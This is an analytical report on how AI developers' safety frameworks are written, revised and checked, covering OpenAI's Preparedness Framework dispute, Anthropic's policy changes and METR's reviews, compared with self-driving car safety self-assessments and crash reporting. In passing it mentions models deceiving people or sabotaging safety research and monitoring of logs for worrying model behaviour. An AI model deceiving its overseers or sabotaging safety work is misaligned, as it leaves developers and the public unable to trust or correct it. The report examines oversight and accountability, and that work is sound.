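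The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is about whether the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, contains a particular condition. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model it rates "high" for a risk such as hacking without first putting safeguards in place. In the system card, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first launch treated as "High capability in the Cybersecurity domain", but said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

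The Midas Project alleged that this rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't implemented them. OpenAI rejected this reading, according to Fortune (2026), but accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

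One of the two readings is much easier to check. If a "high" rating for hacking is enough, an outsider needs only OpenAI's own rating and its list of safeguards, both in the system card. If long-range autonomy is also necessary, the outsider has to show that the model had it, and Gallagher reports that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate this. OpenAI did clarify its intention, but it did so in the safety report for the model in dispute, which doesn't establish what the promise meant beforehand.

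In all of these cases, critics built their argument from dates, scores and ratings that the companies had published. The companies replied to at least some of the charges, but there was nobody to decide who was right. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability that requires information about conduct, a competent body that can demand a justification, and power to impose consequences. Rost rates the US medical device regulator "strong" because it has all three, although this is one analyst's judgement. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model ships.

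Outside watchdogs have no way to detect some departures. Anthropic promises in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to maintain its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. In August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in them that it had not noticed earlier, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had also reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found four shortfalls, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The deadline was precise enough for Anthropic to find the breach, but an outsider would have needed the dates of the tests.

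### How a company can change the promise

Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six. It explained that the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. Someone who read only the new policy would not know the company had missed the old deadline. The policy page prevents this by listing past versions with their dates and a summary of each change.

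Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Several come with a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. The May 2025 redline shows that Anthropic amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

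The page offers no redline for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, though Anthropic published its reasons separately. The earlier policy made "if-then" commitments: if a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself against them.

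Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the if-then rules had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models fell short of the thresholds. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but such pressure is a drawback of precise promises. If crossing a threshold would halt a company's business, the company has a reason to measure in its own favor, and outsiders usually can't see the measurements.

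On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. The dated entries on the page show the order of these events, but not whether the first caused the second.

Researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, took a mixed view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and they welcomed the new public risk reports. But they noted that these reports still rely largely on the company's own word, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

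A later edit made the promise more precise. Version 3.0 had set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to researchers' productivity or to progress in what AI can do. In April Anthropic specified the second, and said that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. By October, the company would have been far past its threshold on the productivity reading, but was close to it on the other. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Outside evaluators estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before.

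A framework's version history can miss changes that a company makes elsewhere. OpenAI clarified its rule on long-range autonomy in a system card, and xAI explained its exemption for coding models only after the Midas Project had material for its comparison. Someone reading only the frameworks would have missed both statements.

### What the laws add

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

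| | What companies must produce | Who can enforce it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A public framework | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | The European Commission, under the AI Act, since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

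SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, Fortune reported. But ordinary readers who spot a breach of a framework can't sue the company. They have to persuade the attorney general to act.

The Midas Project alleged in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI had violated SB 53. To win such a case, the state would have to show that OpenAI had misread its own framework, so the ambiguity that stopped readers from settling the matter would also help OpenAI in court. The Midas Project's cases had evidently not led to penalties by the time Gallagher wrote in spring 2026, since the article's subtitle complains that companies aren't following their own rules and that "no one is making them".

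The fines may not deter anyone either. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, which is 730,000 times the maximum fine for one violation in California. European fines could be much larger because they depend on revenue, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million.

### Did legal force make the promises more specific?

Anthropic has separate legal and voluntary frameworks, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Its Transparency Hub presents the two side by side (Anthropic, 2026). Gallagher describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for each.

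The same company wrote both documents about the same kinds of danger within a few months, so a difference in competence or culture can't explain the gap. If Gallagher's description is fair, legal force made Anthropic more cautious. A detailed promise in a binding document gives a regulator more to enforce, and the law lets the company decide how much to promise.

A more innocent explanation is that a document written to match a statute may be shorter simply because the statute requires less. Anthropic writes in a footnote to its policy that laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, and that it deals with these "in separate compliance frameworks". Comparing Anthropic's own documents also reveals little about companies that publish only one framework, since they might write cautiously throughout.

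The weakening of the Responsible Scaling Policy is worse evidence about SB 53. It came less than two months after the law took effect, but it changed the voluntary document, and the reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky gave were about competitors and internal pressure.

Anthropic's voluntary reporting became more detailed. Its August 2026 Risk Report ran to 186 pages and began with a summary of the thresholds Anthropic had changed since the previous one. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was revealing much that it didn't have to, including some alarming findings. The added detail is consistent with a company explaining itself more freely when doing so creates no enforceable duty, but also with a company having more to explain.

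Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed content may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but objects to leaving them to the companies. Gallagher thinks an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

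### A report seen from outside and inside

The most revealing test of a framework in 2026 concerned Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company could "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double the normal rate. In that case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. The normal rate means both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.

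In the policy's worked example, more computing power and better algorithms together make a 9-fold difference in a normal year. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold difference (9 × 9).

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the overall speed-up was greater than 2.

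The outside evaluator METR read both versions and calculated, from figures in the private one, that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would turn a 9-fold yearly gain into a 76-fold one, close to the 81-fold gain that would meet the threshold. An acceleration of 1.2 would give only a 14-fold gain, yet "not yet by a factor of 2" would be equally true of it. A reader who followed Milgrom's advice and assumed the most worrying figure compatible with a vague statement would have correctly guessed just under 2.

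METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, and thought the public report understated the acceleration. METR did not accuse Anthropic of lying. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. The public had no way to know how close the company was to it.

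Inside access covers several different arrangements. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact or veto their review, but did neither. In May, METR had published two versions of its review of Anthropic's previous report, the second because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026). Unlike an outside reader, a reviewer with inside access may get a report changed as well as criticise it.

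METR had much more information for its study of AI research in October. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The data on them were important because people who see only public releases can miss a change in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could support the explanation that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models make this explanation untenable.

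Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Their main calculation from test scores gave 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A numerical threshold is of limited help when it falls within the range of uncertainty. A company could still publish its range, and readers would learn much more from that than from "not yet".

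Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material included forecasts for future models and METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and listed what it could and couldn't discuss. It wrote that the result left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

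Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with much of what METR had found. McCandlish wrote in a post, which Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. As reported, the reply did not address the charge that the August report had understated the acceleration.

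The arrangement resembles the one STREAM recommends for hazardous biological details. METR's verdict was specific enough for others to use. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. At the time, 6 November, Anthropic was saying only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

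### The threshold in a securities filing

That phrase came from a document for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which in the United States requires a registration statement, known as an S-1, describing the business and its risks. Regulators don't vouch for its contents. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice on its cover that they have not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The pressure to be accurate comes mainly from investors, who can sue over false or misleading statements that matter to the value of their shares. Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Potential claims on that scale are far larger than SB 53's $1 million fines.

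Anthropic revised a paragraph of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) twice in about two weeks, and Zinner compared the versions. In the original, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to identify one in time. On 10 November it removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and stated that it had now met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

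The 2 November edit acknowledged a problem that the filing had previously described only as possible. Liability gives a company good reason to make that kind of correction, since warning investors that something may happen can mislead them if it already has. But METR's investigation may also have prompted the changes. Its access to Anthropic ended on 29 October, and it published its findings on 5 November, between the two amendments. Readers can't tell from the filings alone whether the changes were prompted by lawyers, METR or new data. Liability also didn't make the rest of the S-1 especially informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the original mostly repetitive boilerplate that played down the dangers of AI.

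In the final statement, Anthropic gives a definite verdict but doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The forecasts that might answer these questions are among the material it withheld from METR's public report. If progress later slowed, that would not prove the statement false, because Anthropic was describing an expectation.

Readers could also easily have thought the company was contradicting itself. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the new determination, because the system card concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's expected rate of progress. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its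 policy page. Someone who followed only Anthropic's safety documents would have read the system card's statement and missed the determination.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy includes other plans, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all participants in its established bug bounties combined. Only Anthropic can measure most of this, but the policy requires Risk Reports on the company's progress and a review by at least one outside expert. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and that more reports would follow.

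## What did self-driving car companies disclose when they chose the format themselves?

Developers of self-driving cars have published voluntary safety reports since 2017, longer than AI companies have published safety frameworks. Their US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first proposed a signed checklist, but within a year it invited companies to report in any format they liked. Since 2021 it has also required them to report crashes, so outsiders can compare the companies' safety claims with some of what happens on the road.

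### The checklist that nobody signed

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) proposed a "Safety Assessment" letter covering 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection, testing and ethics. For each area, a company would mark that it met the guidance, did not meet it, or considered it not applicable. An authorised official would sign and date every answer, adding their name and title. The White House (2016) described carmakers as signing the assessment to "certify" their vehicles.

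The letter was mostly a checkbox attestation, but it was more demanding than the tick for M-4. Each letter covered one automated driving system, and a company would have to send a new one after any significant update, such as allowing the car to drive on faster roads or at night. NHTSA could also ask for more detail. *Supporting Statement for Vehicle Performance Guidance*, part of NHTSA's application for permission to collect the letters, describes a plan to publish them and have five engineers each spend four hours reviewing every letter for "technical completeness", or 80 minutes of an engineer's time per area. That would be enough time to notice a missing answer, but probably not to find out whether a car could reliably detect cyclists.

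The letter was to take effect once NHTSA had completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act and published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The letter cleared the review in January 2017, according to NHTSA's *Reports, Forms, and Record Keeping Requirements* (2017). That March, NHTSA (2017) told Pennsylvania legislators that it had released templates. But the notice never appeared, and no manufacturer submitted a letter, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Secretary Chao Revamps Federal Policies for Automated Vehicles (Pt. 1)* (2017). NHTSA had expected 45 companies to be submitting letters within three years.

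The letter therefore can't show how companies behave when they have to sign a checklist. Companies might have marked "meets" 15 times, or a nervous official might have refused to sign a claim the engineers couldn't support. Only the letter's design can be compared with what replaced it.

### From "meets" to "was considered"

In September 2017, NHTSA replaced the letter with the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), a public report on 12 safety elements. The guidance that introduced it, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, lets each company choose the format.

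| | 2016 letter | 2017 self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | Meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable | The element "was considered", or not applicable |
| Signature | A named official for each area | None requested |
| After a significant update | A new letter | Companies "will presumably wish to update" |
| Review by NHTSA | About 20 hours of engineers' time planned | None |
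| Publication | On a government website | By the company, with a link from NHTSA |

The change in the suggested answers most affects whether outsiders can check a disclosure. A company that considered a safety measure and rejected it as too expensive could truthfully write that the measure "was considered". To refute that, an outsider would have to prove that nobody at the company had thought about the subject. Companies also no longer had the option of admitting that a system did not meet the guidance.

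NHTSA had some good reasons for the change. Some companies had thought they had to send the letter before testing a car, even though it was voluntary. The agency also pointed out that there was no single standard for judging how a company handled each element, so "meets this guidance area" was already a doubtful claim. A signature would have identified who was responsible for the answer, but it wouldn't have made the answer's meaning clearer.

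NHTSA dropped elements such as privacy and ethics, and explained that it had kept those that affected vehicle safety, had some consensus behind them and had "feasible metrics for evaluation". In the new guidance, though, NHTSA didn't ask companies to report any of these metrics. Under "Validation Methods", the element on testing, it suggested simulation, test tracks and public roads and said that an independent party could do the testing, but it didn't ask companies to report how often the car failed.

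NHTSA published an example, the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, which covers one element, crashworthiness (how well a vehicle protects people in a collision), for an invented four-seat vehicle. The template suggests summarizing simulations, physical tests, the benchmarks used, and protection for children and pedestrians, but it has no field for a result. Companies needed the least help with crashworthiness, since carmakers had been crash-testing vehicles for decades. The template offers no guidance on how to report the testing of driving software.

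### Who published one?

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) counts 59 developers of automated driving systems as of October 2024, 27 of which (46%) had published a VSSA or supplied a web page instead. Two of the 27 had only a web page and four had links that no longer worked, which leaves 21 dated documents, or 36% of the developers.

Several companies had updated their full documents, although the agency wrote that it was not aware of any that had. The truck developer Aurora calls its 2022 report a "third edition". The robotaxi company Waymo published a report in October 2017 (Waymo, 2017) and another in 2020, and Uber updated its report in 2020.

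NHTSA's figures also look inconsistent unless companies replaced old documents with new ones. The 2025 notice dates only one document to 2018, but six companies had published by November of that year, according to the Eno Center for Transportation (2018). NHTSA knew of 26 VSSAs by December 2020, according to its earlier notice, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2021). If the 27 included every company that had ever published, only one more would have joined in almost four years, but the 2025 notice dates 16 documents to 2021 or later. NHTSA probably counted the 27 companies on its list at the time and used the dates of their latest editions.

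The current index, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists 26 companies. It separately names nine more, including Argo AI, Lyft, TuSimple and Uber, whose links the agency removed because they had stopped working. NHTSA links to the reports instead of hosting copies, so a report can disappear from the index when a company closes or redesigns its website. Not all of the 26 represent active programmes. Apple abandoned its car project in 2024, and Nuro, which is also on the list, has owned the truck start-up Ike since 2020. Tesla, which launched a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, is in neither group.

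NHTSA has also lowered the number of respondents it expects each year, from 60 in its 2017 estimate to 20 in 2021 and four in 2025. It estimates that each report takes about 600 hours to prepare, which may discourage some companies, but letting companies choose the format doesn't seem to have attracted most of the industry.

### Three companies on testing

The VSSAs that Waymo, Uber and Aurora have each published show what a company can do when it chooses the format. Testing is a good element to compare because every developer does it.

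Waymo's 48-page safety report (Waymo, 2020) cites more than 20 million miles of testing on public roads and over 15 billion in simulation. It also describes a secondary computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The mileage is a specific claim that an auditor with Waymo's records could check. But it covers more than a decade and five generations of vehicles, so a reader can't tell how much of it tested the version then on the road. Like OpenAI's count of its red teamers, the mileage measures effort, and it doesn't show how well the cars drove.

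VentureBeat reported that less than 0.4% of the 20 million road miles, or 74,000, were driverless. On the rest, a person could take over if the car made a mistake. VentureBeat also reported that some advocates complained that Waymo's yearly safety reports look more like marketing than regulatory filings.

Waymo published much better evidence in a separate paper, which describes every collision and minor contact in 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, most of it with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over. There were 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. The real contacts alone give a rate of about one per 340,000 miles, and adding the simulated ones raises it to one per 130,000. The second rate is more relevant to a car without an operator, but it depends on the simulation being accurate. NHTSA's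 guidance allowed Waymo to include this material in its VSSA but didn't encourage it to.

Uber published its first report in November 2018, eight months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The Eno Center noted that Uber discussed how to measure a car's performance, which Ford mentioned once and the four other companies with reports did not cover. Uber also released an external review of its safety culture by the law firm LeClairRyan. This is the closest any of the three came to assurance, though a review of safety culture doesn't establish that the software can recognise pedestrians.

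Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) has both specific and vague claims. Aurora writes that its system practised more than two million unprotected left turns (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) in simulation before attempting one on a real road. As with Waymo's miles, the claim gives the number of attempts but not of failures.

Some of the hardware claims are easier to check. Aurora says its laser sensor detects objects 450 metres away, compared with about 200 metres for older designs, and that this gives a vehicle at highway speed nearly 8.5 extra seconds. The arithmetic is right, since a truck at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second and would take about 8.6 seconds to travel the extra 250 metres. Anyone with the sensor could test its range.

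Aurora also specifies that in December 2022 it was operating on public roads in Pennsylvania, California and Texas with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph. Footage of one of its trucks driving itself through Ohio that month could have shown this to be incomplete. Its rule for bad weather is much harder to break. Aurora says it halts self-driving tests "in some of the following circumstances", such as heavy fog and ice, if it has "any concern" about safety. A truck driving itself through thick fog would not contradict this, because Aurora might have had no concern about safety.

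Applying the five questions from the start of this report gives the following picture.

| Question | Waymo, 2020 | Uber, 2018 | Aurora, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the claim about testing? | Over 20 million road miles and 15 billion simulated | An approach to measuring performance | Over two million simulated left turns before the first real one |
| Which system and date? | Five generations of vehicles, up to September 2020 | Uber's test programme after the Tempe crash | The Aurora Driver; operating area given for December 2022 |
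| What would show it false? | Lower totals in the driving logs | Depends on the measures and on Uber publishing results | A lower count in the simulation records, or an earlier turn on a road |
| What evidence is there? | A separate paper on 6.1 million of the miles | The review of safety culture covers a different subject | Records held by Aurora |
| Who else checked? | Nobody named for the mileage | A law firm, for safety culture only | Nobody named for the left turns |

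A free format lets companies volunteer information that a form would not have asked for. Waymo explains that in 2012 it tested a system that drove itself on the freeway but needed a person ready to take over. Drivers trusted it too much and stopped watching the road, so Waymo decided to build cars that need no driver. This account is useful to anyone assessing a competitor's driver-assistance system, but it would not fit in a field for dates or test scores.

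The format also makes it easy to exaggerate. Aurora describes its practices as "meeting and exceeding USDOT guidance requirements", but the guidance has "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism", according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems*, a summary on the agency's website.

Companies share wording in these reports as well. *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019) lists Uber's five safety principles: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit in 2021, uses the same five as its chapter headings. They would suit almost any developer, and Quartz reported that when Uber published the framework in July 2019, it wanted the rest of the industry to join in. Shared headings make reports easier to compare, as long as companies put their own evidence under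 them.

### What the crash investigators wanted

The crash in Tempe shows how little a general statement about testing can reveal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents but can't make rules, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The modified Volvo struck a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The car's operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

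Before the crash, Uber could have written that its cars "detect and respond to pedestrians", which would have sounded reassuring. It would have been more useful to ask how the cars had performed when people crossed mid-block. Someone also needed to ask how Uber checked that its operators were watching the road.

The investigators recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads. They also wanted the agency to evaluate the assessments continually and decide whether each company's safeguards, including its monitoring of operators, were adequate. Neither recommendation would necessarily change the format, so a required report could still be vague, though the agency could send it back.

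Uber responded by expanding its voluntary report. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, reported that the company promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, told Bloomberg that Uber supported "making the public understand what we do" (Claims Journal, 2020). Beuse knew the scheme well, having signed NHTSA's notice about the new self-assessments in December 2017. But Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit four months after the promise, so outsiders had little time to see whether the company would keep its word.

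The investigators' recommendations were still open when NHTSA applied to renew the scheme in 2024. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, supported the renewal but wrote that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, complained that companies did not have to describe any plan for sharing data that could "validate or contradict safety claims". It proposed that each company state how and where it would publish data on its crashes and the distance its vehicles had driven, in addition to anything the law already required.

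The IIHS proposal would let readers test the rest of a VSSA. A company could still write that its cars were safe, but it would also have to cite figures that might contradict that claim.

NHTSA made no changes, replying to both that it was only renewing an existing collection of information based on guidance from 2017, and that revising the guidance was outside the scope of the application. That may be procedurally correct, but the agency had promised in 2017 to update the guidance regularly, and seven years later the 12 elements were the same.

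### Crash reports that companies have to file

NHTSA is much stricter about crashes. An order issued in June 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a less capable driver-assistance system, was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Companies that don't comply can face daily fines.

The report is mostly structured disclosure. A company enters the vehicle's make and model, the date, the place, the speed before the crash, the weather, the worst injury, what the vehicle hit, and whether the airbags deployed. It also writes a short account of the crash. NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet, so a researcher can find every reported crash with a cyclist within minutes, which would be impractical with a collection of VSSAs.

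However, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three of the most informative fields: the version of the driving software, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla had the accounts of its Austin robotaxi crashes withheld in 2025, while Waymo's were generally public. Without the account, a reader may know that a car hit a fixed object at 8 mph, but not whether it had swerved to avoid a child or made an error while parking.

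The order also has no field for the distance a company's fleet has driven, which IIHS wanted companies to disclose. Suppose two companies each report ten crashes in a year. If one drove ten million miles and the other one million, the second crashed ten times as often per mile, but the reports alone would make them look equal.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage on an online safety hub, where it combines that mileage with the crashes it has to report and compares the result with human drivers. It also publishes the underlying data. In its release notes for September 2025, Waymo (2025) listed two reported crashes in Mountain View and none in Atlanta, and explained that it had driven too few miles in either city for a comparison. It also recorded which results it had added to or removed from the data files, so that people using older files could follow the change.

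In July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. The figures covered more than 220 million miles in five cities. This evidence is far stronger than anything in the company's 2020 report, because the crash data come from mandatory filings and other researchers can check the comparison. They still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures and accept its choice of which human drivers to compare against.

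Even 220 million miles is too little driving to show much about deaths alone. The US has about 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving would lead to about three over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as the average would have one death or none about a fifth of the time by chance. The national average also includes rural roads, which are more dangerous than most city streets.

Crash reports can also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In 2025, the Austin school district complained that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses while children might be crossing, which cameras on the buses had recorded. Waymo recalled its software that December.

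NHTSA relaxed the order effective June 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report minor crashes of automated vehicles with property damage of $1,000 or less, or crashes involving driver-assistance systems that were reportable only because a vehicle had to be towed. Comparisons of 2024 with 2026 need to exclude these crashes from the 2024 figures, because otherwise the rule change could look like an improvement in driving.

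### The crash that Cruise did not fully report

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise filed the mandatory reports but left out the dragging. The omission came to light because the car had recorded the whole event on video and several authorities were investigating the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise showed it footage at a meeting that ended with the car's first stop, and that it later learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed that account of the meeting. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

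In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision of its reporting. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Losing its permits and the public's trust probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

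Cruise left the dragging of the pedestrian out of the written account, the least structured field on the form, but the format played only a small part in this omission. If the form had included a field for how far the vehicle moved after first contact, Cruise would have had to enter 20 feet, leave an obvious gap or enter a false number. Someone would still have needed the video to know that the number was false, and NHTSA needed legal powers to punish Cruise.

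A VSSA would have been even less likely to reveal the problem. One of its 12 elements covers what a vehicle does after a crash, and NHTSA suggests "moving the vehicle to a safe position off the roadway". The Cruise car was attempting something very similar when it dragged the woman. A company with that software could have truthfully said that it had considered this element.

### A safety case required by law

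Congress has twice considered requiring developers to explain why their vehicles are safe. In July 2017, a House committee unanimously approved the first SELF DRIVE Act, which the Congressional Research Service (2017) described as the first major legislation on the subject. The bill would have required developers to submit a "safety assessment certification" to NHTSA, but barred the agency from making them wait for a review before putting cars on the road. The House passed the bill six days before NHTSA abandoned its own letter, but the Senate never passed it.

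The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would instead require a safety case, the structured argument from evidence described earlier for AI models. In Aurora's report, the claims a safety case must support depend on how the truck is used. While a human operator is in the cab, for example, Aurora has to show that it hires and trains operators well. When the truck runs without an operator, those claims no longer apply, and Aurora has to show that the truck is safe on its own.

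At the end of 2022, Aurora had finished its safety case for trucks with operators but not for driverless ones. It pledged not to launch its driverless product until that case was complete. This is a better promise than "we put safety first" because it requires a specific document to exist before launch. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, after announcing that it had completed the case. But Aurora decides what counts as complete and the public can't inspect all the evidence, so outsiders can confirm that the announcement came before the launch but not that the argument was sound.

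The value of a compulsory safety case would similarly depend on who reads it. NHTSA could examine confidential test results that a company would not publish, and could question the company about weak steps in its argument. If only the agency saw the case, the public would learn only that it existed, as with the internal safety cases that Google requires for its AI models. Publishing the claims and a summary of the evidence would let other engineers challenge them without exposing the company's software.

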